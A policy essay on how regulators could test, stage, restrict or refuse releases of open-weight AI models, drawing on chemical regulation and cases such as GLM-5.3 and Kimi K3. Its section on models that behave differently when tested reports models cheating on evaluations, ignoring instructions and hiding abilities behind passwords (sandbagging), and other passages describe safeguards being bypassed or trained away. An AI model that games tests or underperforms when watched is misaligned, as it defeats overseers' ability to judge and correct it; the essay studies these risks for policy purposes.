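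Small choices by testers also affect the results. In its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. A regulator would therefore need to specify the tools, prompts, computing budget and number of attempts, much as the OECD specifies conditions for a soil test. It should also ask the developer for the settings under which the model performs best, since an attacker will look for them.

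Evaluators should consider the number of attempts carefully. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. If every attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 22 times would have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A real company might notice the failed attempts, whereas the simulated network had no active defenders. Even if all ten attempts had failed, the result would not have proved much, because a model with a 20 percent chance of success per attempt fails ten times in a row about 11 percent of the time.

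Relying on one test would also have been misleading. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran code of the attacker's choice, which the best closed models did on an average of 20 of 41 tasks. From that result alone, a regulator might not have expected it to complete the network attack. High scores can mislead too. Z.ai reported 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. But noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that in the paper introducing CyberGym, 759 raw crashes yielded only nine previously unknown flaws after people had checked them, or about one flaw for every 84 crashes.

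In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how the tester phrased a request. The model refused most of 30 questions that stated a malicious purpose, and publicly known tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. It refused none of ten tasks that simply involved building an exploit. A regulator that used only the 30 questions would have thought the safeguards fairly good. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it did not test a version with the built-in safeguards removed.

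### After adversarial further training

OpenAI went further in August 2025, before it published gpt-oss-120b. A team led by Eric Wallace trained one version of the model to be as capable as possible at biology tasks relevant to creating threats, and let it browse the web. The team trained another version on exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable computer systems. It then compared both versions with other open models and with OpenAI's closed model o3. Overall, the modified versions performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" level of danger in its safety policy.

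On a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. But DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, whose weights were already public, did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b might add slightly to what people could do in biology without substantially advancing the frontier, and it published the weights.

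OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss is the best template so far for a regulator's second test. Those modifying the model had the original developer's skill and equipment, so the testing covers nearly every attacker a rule could reasonably consider. Its conclusion is less secure than its design, partly because OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided on the release. The comparison with o3 also assumes that o3 was a safe baseline, although OpenAI could monitor o3's users but not people running gpt-oss. Finally, a test on which several models almost match the experts will soon be too easy to distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one.

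A tester also has to decide which attackers to imitate. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. It recommends fixing the description before the tests begin, so developers could include it when they register their tests. Testers could use the budget *B* in the draft rule if it were defined by this description rather than as a sum of money.

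### Full-access audits

Outside auditors can learn more about a model if they have its weights, because they can then modify it and examine what happens inside it instead of only asking it questions. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names full-access audits and training-data filtering as the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risks, though it describes its ratings as its researchers' best guesses.

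The usual objection to full access, that it exposes a developer's most valuable secret, is weak when the developer plans to release the weights. The developer still has a legitimate interest in preventing an early leak, so auditors could work on its premises. The records they need include what the developer removed from the training data and how it trained the model afterwards.

Simulated attacks on the weights can establish only a lower bound on what outsiders could extract, though Tse and colleagues expect them to give a tighter upper bound. If auditors make a model dangerous, they prove that *C*(*B*), the capability a team can obtain with budget *B*, is at least that high, but if they fail, a better team might still succeed. Before a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026, the machine-learning professor David Krueger said of current tests, "They cannot show that it is safe."

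Developers of closed models have the same difficulty. That month Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, even after extensive testing. But the developer of an open model cannot rely on monitoring, so its auditors' effort matters more. Their report should state how much time and computing power they used and which approaches failed.

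### How much effort the safeguards withstand

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai's protections for GLM-5.3 included systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training are in the weights. Anyone who runs a private copy can leave out the other systems, so a durability test should count only the protections in the weights.

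A determined user can undo most of that training. UK AISI reports that people can undo current tamper-resistant training quickly and cheaply. A more recent review by Casper and colleagues, from March 2026, concluded that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training, so developers can only hope to make this onerous. In November, a review by Tse and colleagues added that some common ways of testing these defences make them look more durable than they are. A developer's own test is therefore poor evidence that its safeguards will last. The regulator should pay independent teams to try to break the safeguards, and reward those that succeed.

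Removing dangerous material from the training data works better than adding defences after training, because the model then learns less of it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the data for some of them. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The filtered models still resisted this retraining after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and did so more than ten times better than models with defences added after training. The filtering did not noticeably harm performance on unrelated tasks.

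The result is impressive for a safeguard inside open weights, but 300 million fragments is about 0.05 percent of the 550 billion used to train the models originally, so a well-funded attacker could train them on many more. The models were also small, and the researchers tested knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to make a weapon. The filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it at run time, so the draft rule counts documents and search tools in *C*(*B*).

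Casper and colleagues report that filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training in the 2025 study, but removed many harmless documents. Filtering is also more useful against some dangers than others. It seems to work when a developer removes an entire field of science or engineering, and to fail for narrow topics or for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. OpenAI's team found that one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. Hacking is especially difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering might make a future open model safer in biology while doing little about the abilities that made GLM-5.3 controversial.

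### What the release would add

The draft rule covers a release only if it adds enough to what people can already do. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't systematically measure how much a release adds. The comparison is difficult, partly because testers can choose between two baselines.

For a rule about publishing weights, Kimi K3 is generally better compared with GLM-5.2, then the strongest public model at cyberattacks, than with the best closed models. GLM-5.2's users also faced no monitoring and could keep their copies. Kimi K3 scored eight points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and completed six more steps of the network attack. It looked unthreatening beside the best closed models, which averaged 28.5 steps to its 17. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open models with closed ones, which helps show what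 may become public next but doesn't measure what a particular release adds.

Closed models belong in the baseline to the extent that criminals can use them. But CAISI measured the closed models' full ability by switching off their outer safeguards, which stay on for ordinary customers. Using those scores as the baseline would exaggerate what a criminal can already do, and so understate the marginal risk of an open model. It would be fairer to compare the modified open model with the closed model as an attacker would encounter it, including any known ways around its safeguards.

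For biology, the most direct evidence comes from an uplift trial. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both a harmless task that resembles a step in making a weapon. One group uses existing tools, and the other also gets the new model. These trials need to be large, because a small one can miss a real effect. If 10 percent of people succeed with existing tools and 20 percent succeed with the new model, researchers need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

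Even a good measurement of added capability doesn't establish how much harm will follow. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out in early October, more than a month after the weights became public, that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. This is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence of safety, since attackers rarely announce which model they used. Fasano and colleagues themselves accept that defenders can benefit from the same abilities.

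### When a passed test expires

GLM-5.3's development is the hardest case for this sequence. Z.ai said that it used the same 700-billion-weight base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from later training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A base model is the result of the first and most expensive phase of training. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score was more than double its predecessor's. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled.

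GLM-5.2 had been public for two months when Z.ai announced its successor. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could, in principle, have trained GLM-5.2 further in a similar way. Z.ai may have started from an earlier, unpublished version, so outsiders might have found it harder. But an accurate test of GLM-5.2 on the day of its release would have measured abilities that further training could soon double.

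Part of the problem is the budget, because a team imitating a small criminal group would not have tried training on Z.ai's scale. The other part is that training methods and practice environments improve over time, so *C*(*B*) rises even if *B* and the original files stay the same. Z.ai could have produced a better estimate in June by first carrying out the training that led to GLM-5.3, but no developer could build its next model every time it had to decide whether to publish the current one.

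It also matters whether Z.ai was trying to improve these abilities. Z.ai called them "emergent" in its announcement, meaning they arose from more general training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model specifically to get better at security work. Both accounts could be partly true. If general training in programming was enough, a well-meant project based on an open model could unintentionally produce a dangerous derivative, and testers would have to try both ordinary and malicious further training.

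The case also shows a mistake in the draft criteria. They use a single large budget, *B*, to compare *C*(*B*) with *P*(*B*), the most that the same team could achieve without the new release. A team as capable as Z.ai could have made something like GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2, so the new release adds almost nothing for that team and the draft would not cover it. But it adds a great deal for someone with no training budget, because Z.ai has already done the training. The regulator should compare *C* and *P* at every budget up to *B*, and cover the release if the gap reaches *D* at any of them.

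### Safety margins and retesting

Toxicologists allow for what their tests miss by adding a safety margin. They often take the highest dose that did no observed harm to animals, divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and divide it by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. A regulator of model weights could similarly require a model's measured capability to be well below the danger level *T*, in case others improve the model after release.

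GLM-5.3 gives a rough idea of how large that margin might have to be. If its score of 54.4 percent is more than double its predecessor's, the increase was more than 27 points. If a regulator set *T* at 50 on ExploitBench and required a margin of 27 points, a model would have to score below 23 to pass. GLM-5.2 would pass with CAISI's first score of 21.4 and fail with the later score of 24, so the decision would depend on which official test the regulator used, and the difference between the two is unexplained.

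A margin that large would also catch many models that nobody would make dangerous. One jump by one developer is a poor basis for a general rule, whereas toxicologists base their factors of 10 on decades of experience. It would be better to use the margin to decide which models need a longer attempt at adversarial training, and to revise it as testers learn how much public models usually improve after release.

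Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever its developer makes an important change to the training data, later training, design, tools or release plan. A regulator could also require retesting after two events outside the developer's control: a new training method greatly improves similar models, or a public derivative scores far above its original. Test results should also expire if the developer waits too long to release the model, perhaps after three months. On release day, the regulator should check a digital fingerprint of the files to confirm they are the ones tested.

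Retesting is most useful before publication, when the developer can still change its plans. Afterwards, the results are useful only for warning defenders and updating the baseline for the next decision. GLM-5.3 and any derivative another company makes from it should each count as a new model for testing, however much they share with a model already approved.

### Models that behave differently when tested

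All these measurements assume that a model performs as well as it can and follows the rules of the test. Tse and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Irregular had a similar problem with GLM-5.3, which repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) also describes the model breaking the rules. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is. Z.ai restricted internet access during its own ExploitBench runs to prevent cheating, and a regulator's testers should also read the records of successful attempts before counting them.

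A model that performs worse when it detects a test is more dangerous, because it could pass the test and then perform at full ability for anyone who downloads it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Models from any country could have this problem, so the same checks should apply to all of them.

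Adversarial further training offers some protection against hidden abilities. In a 2024 experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A small amount of further training on good examples often restored the ability without the password. If a model improves suddenly after very little training, testers should suspect that it already had the ability and investigate further.

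The method was less reliable when the researchers lacked good examples. Good examples may not exist for tasks a model can do better than any human expert. Testers could instead reward the model for results, and look inside it for signs that it recognises the test. Neither approach is dependable enough to support a confident finding of safety, so the regulator should record the result as uncertain rather than as a pass.

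## Deciding whether to release, stage, restrict or refuse

Even good tests do not settle whether a developer should publish its weights. Two governments could reach different decisions from the same results because one needs the model more or tolerates more risk. In the 1970s, American chemical regulators often confused such disagreements with disagreements about evidence, and the remedy they adopted is a useful starting point for model weights.

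### Separating the estimate from the decision

In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which prohibited food additives that caused cancer in people or animals at any dose. When the FDA invoked it against artificial sweeteners, critics objected that the laboratory rats had received unrealistic doses. Public health campaigners replied that better methods were revealing harms that had always existed. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, regulators had the same fight over asbestos, formaldehyde and many other substances. The two sides disagreed about how cautious the government should be, but they argued mostly about the studies.

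Congress directed the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to examine the problem. The resulting 1983 report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (usually called the Red Book), distinguishes risk assessment, which estimates how large a harm is and how certain that estimate is, from risk management, which is the choice of what to do about it. Officials who mix the two may adjust the estimate to suit a policy they already prefer, or present a political choice as though science had dictated it. The council's committee did not want to move assessment into a separate agency, because assessors need to know what questions the decision-makers face.

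The Red Book divides assessment into four steps, which carry over fairly well to weights:

1. Hazard identification establishes whether a substance can cause a particular harm. For a model, testers look for dangerous uses, such as help with making a biological weapon.
2. Dose-response assessment measures how the harm grows with the dose. The counterpart is how much more often attackers succeed with the model's help.
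3. Exposure assessment estimates how much of the substance people encounter. For weights, it estimates who could obtain the files and modify them.
4. Risk characterisation combines these findings and states how uncertain they are.

Assessors have to fill gaps in the data with assumptions, and the choice of assumption can matter more than the data. Toxicologists who assume that harm falls in proportion to dose all the way to zero can get estimates many times higher than those who assume a safe threshold. Someone assessing model weights makes a similar choice about how skilled attackers are. A regulator could ask for estimates under two or three stated assumptions, so that the choice isn't hidden in a single number.

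The separation is easy to undo. The essay on forever chemicals describes a recent memo in which the EPA's deputy administrator told staff to stop using the agency's central programme for assessing chemicals and handed the work to its policy offices. Critics have also doubted the whole approach. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader thought ever more refined calculations could become a permanent excuse for delay, and the risk consultant Peter Sandman warned that experts who ignore public anger will lose the public's trust. Both objections are good reasons to publish the decision and its reasoning along with the numbers.

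Under a rule on weights, the assessors would estimate what a modified model can do. A politically accountable regulator would set the danger level *T* and the minimum added capability *D*, and would say in writing how much risk it accepts. OpenAI and Z.ai did both jobs themselves when they released gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.3.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a government deciding whether to develop a natural area. The government can still build later if it waits, but it cannot restore the wilderness if it builds and then learns that the land was worth more undeveloped. Arrow and Fisher showed that the chance to learn before an irreversible act has value even for someone who does not mind taking risks. In the same year Claude Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with the average outcome will choose the irreversible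 option too often.

Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 and that waiting for a test reduces this to 8. The model has a 5 percent chance of being harmful, in which case releasing it does damage worth 100. The regulator refuses release if the test finds the harm, and the test never flags a safe model.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 10 − (0.05 × 100) = 5 |
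| Wait for a perfect test | 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of harmful models | 7.6 − (0.025 × 92) = 5.3 |
| Never release | 0 |

Let *B* be the benefit here (not the attacker's budget, as in the draft criteria), *c* the cost of waiting, *H* the harm, *p* the chance of harm and *s* the share of harmful models that the test catches. Waiting is better than releasing at once if

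*p* × *s* × (*H* − *B* + *c*) > *c*

The left side is what the regulator can expect to save by catching a harmful model, minus the benefit lost by blocking it. With these numbers, *s* has to exceed about 43 percent.

Waiting is also less valuable if another developer may publish an equally harmful model, because the damage would then happen anyway. With a perfect test, waiting is better than releasing at once only if the chance of this is below 52 percent. With a test that catches half of harmful models, the chance must be below 12 percent. If the weaker test also raised false alarms that led the regulator to refuse 10 percent of safe models, the value of waiting would drop from 5.3 to about 4.5, less than the value of releasing at once.

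The result in this example depends mostly on irreversibility. If the developer could switch the model off after a tenth of the damage, as is usually possible with a hosted model, releasing it at once would be worth at least 9, more than waiting for even a perfect test.

The example also shows why most open models should not have to wait. If the chance of harm is below about 2.2 percent, even a perfect test is not worth running. That threshold falls as the possible harm grows, to 0.2 percent if the damage is valued at 1,000. A regulator would therefore want to delay a model that might help cause a pandemic on much weaker suspicion than one that might help with fraud.

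Waiting has this value only if somebody learns something or prepares in the meantime. A regulator that leaves a model in a queue for three months before it starts testing has delayed the release without gaining anything.

### How chemical law allows some uses and forbids others

Chemical regulators can usually permit some uses of a substance and ban the rest. The Stockholm Convention restricts DDT but lets countries make and use it against insects that carry disease, provided they follow the World Health Organization's guidance and have no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. Countries that use DDT join a public register and report every three years, and the treaty's members regularly review whether anyone still needs it.

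Health workers spray DDT on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest. This takes far less DDT than spraying cotton fields, though it still exposes the people who live in the houses. The exemption limits both the purpose and the amount, and governments have to stop people from diverting supplies to farming.

For many other listed chemicals, the treaty allows specific exemptions that normally expire after five years. A country has to register for each one, and the members may extend it by up to five years. Once no country is registered for an exemption, it closes to new registrations. When governments listed PFOA, for example, they allowed exemptions for making semiconductors and for firefighting foam already installed in fixed systems. Because the exemptions expire, whoever wants to continue has to justify it. The proposed EU restriction on PFAS may also include exemptions for particular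 uses.

The Montreal Protocol has the best-known test of this kind. Under Decision IV/25, adopted in 1992, a use of an ozone-destroying chemical counts as essential only if it is necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society, and if no acceptable alternative is technically and economically feasible. Even then, the treaty's members may allow new production only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and existing or recycled stocks cannot meet the need. A government nominates a use, a panel of technical experts reviews it, and the members decide.

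The members applied the test strictly to halons, which are used to put out fires. They allowed no new production in industrial countries for 1994, because alternatives existed for most purposes and firefighters could recycle halons from old equipment. They were more lenient with CFCs in asthma inhalers, because patients needed the medicine and substitutes took years to develop. They kept approving limited amounts, which shrank as new inhalers reached the market. Even so, many American patients paid more after cheap generic CFC inhalers disappeared at the end of 2008.

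### The same options for weights

An essential-use exemption for model weights requires some form of restricted access, because anyone can use published weights for any purpose. A government can allow CFCs in inhalers and forbid them in hairspray, but it cannot confine the use of published weights to hospitals.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* sets out several stages between a closed service and publication. The company publishes open models and sells a service that lets customers fine-tune models on its servers, so it has an interest in both. It would first give defenders early access through its servers, then let vetted defenders fine-tune the model, let safety researchers examine the weights, and give the public monitored access. It says that publication need not follow automatically. The main options look like this:

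| Option | What outsiders get | Can the developer still end access? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Everyone gets the files | No |
| Stage | Vetted users first, the public later | Until the files are public |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers adapt the model on the developer's servers | Yes |
| Supervised research | Researchers study the weights on secure machines | Yes |
| Controlled download | Named organisations hold the files | Only if every holder keeps them secure |
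| Refuse | Nothing | There is no outside access to end |

The question from Decision IV/25 about alternatives helps in choosing among these options. A company that wants a model to write in its house style can probably use hosted fine-tuning. Interpretability researchers need access to the weights, but they can often work on somebody else's secure machines. A hospital that may not send patient records elsewhere, or an organisation that cannot rely on an outside provider, has a stronger claim to hold a copy.

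The condition about existing stocks also has a close equivalent for open models, because older public models can meet many needs, as existing stocks of halon did. If a hospital can do the same job with a model released last year, its needs don't justify publishing a dangerous new one.

*Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, raises the possibility that in future only verified users could download some weights, and only for approved purposes. This most closely resembles the DDT exemption, but the risk of a leak grows with the number of holders. If each holder has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the files in a year, 20 holders have an 18 percent chance of at least one leak, and 100 holders have a 63 percent chance. One leak can make the weights public everywhere, whereas a stolen drum of DDT can contaminate only a limited area of land. Controlled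 downloads therefore suit small numbers of organisations with strong security.

The essential-use test would also be a bad starting point for ordinary models. The Montreal Protocol's members already knew that CFCs destroyed ozone when they asked which uses to exempt. Nobody has shown comparable harm from most open models, and much of their value comes from uses that no committee would have thought of. A developer should have to justify particular uses only after testing has found a serious danger.

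Chemical law puts time limits on exemptions, but for open weights time limits would work better on refusals, because the copies remain after a permission to publish expires. Thinking Machines points out that a model too risky to publish today may become less so as society's defences improve. A regulator could therefore refuse release for six months at a time and have to justify each renewal with current evidence, whereas in chemical law the user has to justify continuing an exemption.

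### What two weeks achieved for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. According to Axios, it let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. The weights came out on 28 August. The developers of the leading American closed models also restrict the models' strongest hacking abilities, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts their permanent registration requirements with Z.ai's temporary ones.

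By the earlier calculation, a delay this short is easy to justify. If a model is useful for a year, a two-week delay loses about 4 percent of its benefit, or 0.4 of the 10. With the other numbers unchanged, the wait is worthwhile if testers catch at least about 9 percent of harmful models. A twelve-week delay loses about 2.3, so it is better than the two-week delay only if the extra time raises the share of harmful models caught by roughly 40 percentage points.

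Two weeks is enough for a prepared team to repeat a standard set of attacks. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 appeared before the weights were due, so outsiders can feasibly check a model before release. For GLM-5.3, however, the main outside assessments came after release, when defenders could still use the results but it was too late to affect the decision to publish. The American government published its assessment on 17 September, Anthropic's researchers followed on 29 September, and AsiaOne reported Irregular's tests on 29 October.

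The safeguards are less convincing, because Fasano and colleagues could still bypass them with simple techniques after the review. They may have been weaker before, but Z.ai could do little in two weeks about the deeper problem that anyone with the files can remove the safeguards through further training.

The delay could have helped most by giving defenders a head start. Z.ai's public ledger listed 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek. At about the time of the announcement, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the rest confidential. A maintainer has to confirm each flaw, then write and publish a fix, which users have to install. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems receive a fix every 30 days, 72 percent are still vulnerable after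 two weeks and 12.5 percent after 90 days.

Two weeks was therefore a reasonable time for a last check but short for repairs. Maintainers may have learned of some flaws well before August, which would have given them a longer head start. A better rule would make the final stage depend on results, such as fixes for the most serious flaws, and set a deadline so that one slow maintainer could not delay the release indefinitely.

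The licence added little protection against misuse. According to ifeng's *GLM-5.3*, it requires a security review only for companies that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model to others as a service, so the review does not cover criminals. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. The model's size is a more practical obstacle for casual users, since KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes.

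### The case against refusal

The argument over refusing releases became public in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. American officials accused the company of distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and talked about sanctions. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that Beijing was also considering export controls on Chinese models, including open-weight ones.

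On 24 July, twenty-five companies and organisations published NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, and the total soon passed 230.

Open weights widen access and give users local control of their data. The signatories add that open weights extend competition from model developers to cloud services, chips and applications. Customers can also avoid depending on one supplier. If a few closed models dominate, a fault or break-in at one company can affect everyone who relies on it, and outsiders may be unable to see what went wrong.

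They also claim that openness can make AI safer, because more people can look for flaws and defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They accept that the developer cannot control weights after release, but conclude that the response should be testing and protections linked to "real and demonstrated harms" rather than prohibition.

For example, when OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face's systems that month, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. This meant sending them real attack commands and malicious code, and their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Uren, it reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and none of its sensitive data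 left the company.

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert accepts that a government may sometimes have to block a release, but only with clear evidence on two points. The release would have to make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do. Blocking it would also have to meaningfully reduce the danger, rather than lead people to get the same thing from another country or website. By catastrophic harm he means mass casualties or comparable damage to whole systems, not fraud, abuse or faulty products.

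Buytaert would otherwise allow publication. He once wanted something like an FDA for software but gave up the idea, because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses and a general-purpose model has too many uses to list. He also shares the worry that strict rules would protect the largest laboratories from competition.

### How far the replies succeed

Dario Amodei declined to sign the letter. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, he agreed that open models can widen access and competition but rejected the claims that they necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders. He thought that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would not address the real threat, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked for controls on chips and distillation, and for mandatory testing. Both NVIDIA, which sells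 chips to the people who run open models, and Anthropic have a commercial interest in the outcome.

Waiting for demonstrated harm is the weakest part of the letter. It is a sensible policy for products that a company can recall, but nobody can withdraw an open model after it has demonstrably caused a catastrophe. The comparison with open-source software has a related weakness, because programmers can read source code, fix a mistake and distribute an update, whereas researchers still cannot read a model's weights in that way.

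The letter's argument about dependence is much stronger. Hosted fine-tuning gives customers many of the benefits of open weights, but the provider can still raise prices or cut them off. Vetting does not solve this. A regulator that refuses a release should take that dependence into account, especially if the only alternative comes from one or two companies.

The Hugging Face case shows that safeguards on closed models can block legitimate users when they most need help. Providers could reduce the problem by approving incident responders in advance, but a small company may not have applied before it is attacked, and some investigators cannot send their evidence to anyone. The case is a weaker argument for publishing every new model, because Hugging Face succeeded with one that was already public and well behind the best closed models at building attacks. Defenders could have kept using GLM-5.2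 while a regulator delayed GLM-5.3. One investigation also does not establish whether attackers or defenders gain more overall when both have the same model.

That uncertainty divides people who otherwise agree. On 17 August, three weeks after OpenAI joined the letter, the company's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills close to those of the leading models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His warning is compatible with opposing a ban, but harder to reconcile with the letter's confident claim that openness favours defence.

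Buytaert's first question closely matches the draft rule's requirement for added capability. His second concerns the chance, used in the earlier calculation, that somebody else will publish an equally harmful model. These are the right questions, but his demand for clear evidence suits a long refusal better than a short delay. In the worked example, waiting for a good test is better than releasing the model immediately, even though the model is 95 percent likely to be harmless. A regulator that needed clear evidence of catastrophe before ordering the test would have to allow the release without it.

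The second question also creates a collective action problem. If five governments each expect developers in the other four countries to publish, all five will conclude that refusing achieves nothing, although they could reduce the danger by refusing together. Even a country that refuses alone may benefit from the delay. If a comparable model appears elsewhere four months later, defenders will have had four months to prepare. Buytaert's question should therefore be how much time a refusal would gain and what people could do with it.

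### How much evidence each decision needs

The evidence a regulator needs should depend on how much its decision burdens others. A brief hold is a small burden, so reasonable suspicion and a specific testing plan should be enough to justify one. The draft criteria already provide grounds for suspicion. The regulator would state in advance what it hopes to learn, and the hold would end if testing had not started on time.

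Before permitting publication after a hold, the regulator should seek evidence like that gathered by Thinking Machines for its Inkling models. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. It found no material risk beyond that posed by existing open models. The company made the final decision itself, which is at odds with the Red Book, but a regulator could use the same evidence. Inkling was not among the most capable models, and Thinking Machines accepts that the balance will change as its models approach the frontier.

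Staging makes sense when testers have found a danger that defenders can reduce in a known time, such as a software flaw that maintainers can fix. Biological dangers may require supervised research or hosted use for a long time. Governments cannot distribute a vaccine for an unknown virus as quickly as maintainers can distribute a software patch, and a model that can explain how to make a weapon does not become harmless after a few months of monitored access.

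The regulator should need evidence close to what Buytaert asks for to refuse publication for longer, including an estimate of how much time the refusal would gain. It should also show that no modification the developer is willing to make would remove the danger, and it should still allow any safe hosted or supervised uses. Requiring certainty on any of these points would repeat the mistake that paralysed the EPA after the asbestos case.

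Developers could release open models on a predictable schedule, so that people who build on them can plan around delays. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that leading American laboratories commit to such a schedule for capable open models, publishing each one only after it passes independent risk evaluations. In exchange, Congress would let the laboratories cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. A schedule would also put pressure on evaluators to approve each model by the promised date, so the agreement would need to let a developer substitute a safer model when the planned one fails.

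## Finding legal powers that reach a release of weights

A regulator can delay or refuse a release only if a law gives it authority over publishing. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires a developer to get permission before uploading weights, and China has only proposed a rule that might have that effect. All three have powers that lawmakers wrote for other problems, and some of these give regulators partial authority over a release.

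### Making, importing and selling a file

Chemical laws such as TSCA and REACH mostly apply when a company makes, imports or sells a substance. At each of those points, there is a business that regulators can inspect and a measurable quantity of the substance.

Training is the nearest equivalent to manufacture. Few companies can train a leading model, so they are easy to find, but a law on training would cover closed models as well as open ones and would not settle whether a developer may publish the weights. Copying is also a kind of manufacture, but a rule on making copies would apply to everyone who downloads a popular model, and that is far too many people to inspect.

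Import rules are useful in chemical law because they give a regulator somebody local to deal with. If a factory in China ships a new chemical to Rotterdam, a European importer generally has to register it. When people download weights from abroad, there is no equivalent importer. GLM-5.3 was downloaded 410,000 times in one month, so there were in effect up to 410,000 small imports, none of them checked by customs.

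Sale is the easiest of the three to adapt, even though the developer of an open model usually charges nothing. European product law has long applied to goods that a company gives away, and the EU AI Act takes the same approach.

### What the AI Act requires of open models

The Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to a developer that supplies one in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a first upload to a public repository as placing a model on the market. The developer that uploads the model, not the repository, is its "provider" and has the legal duties, wherever it is based.

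This definition has gaps. A volunteer who re-uploads a deleted model is not supplying it for the first time, and a hobbyist who publishes one for fun may not be engaging in commercial activity. A developer outside the EU can also exclude the European market "in a clear and unequivocal way". If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, that company becomes the provider. Meta has used licence terms since 2024 to withhold some of its Llama models from people and companies based in the EU. These terms determine who is responsible for a product, but they don't stop a European from downloading the files.

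Providers normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties, and those based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. To qualify for these exemptions, they must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires large users to get separate permission.

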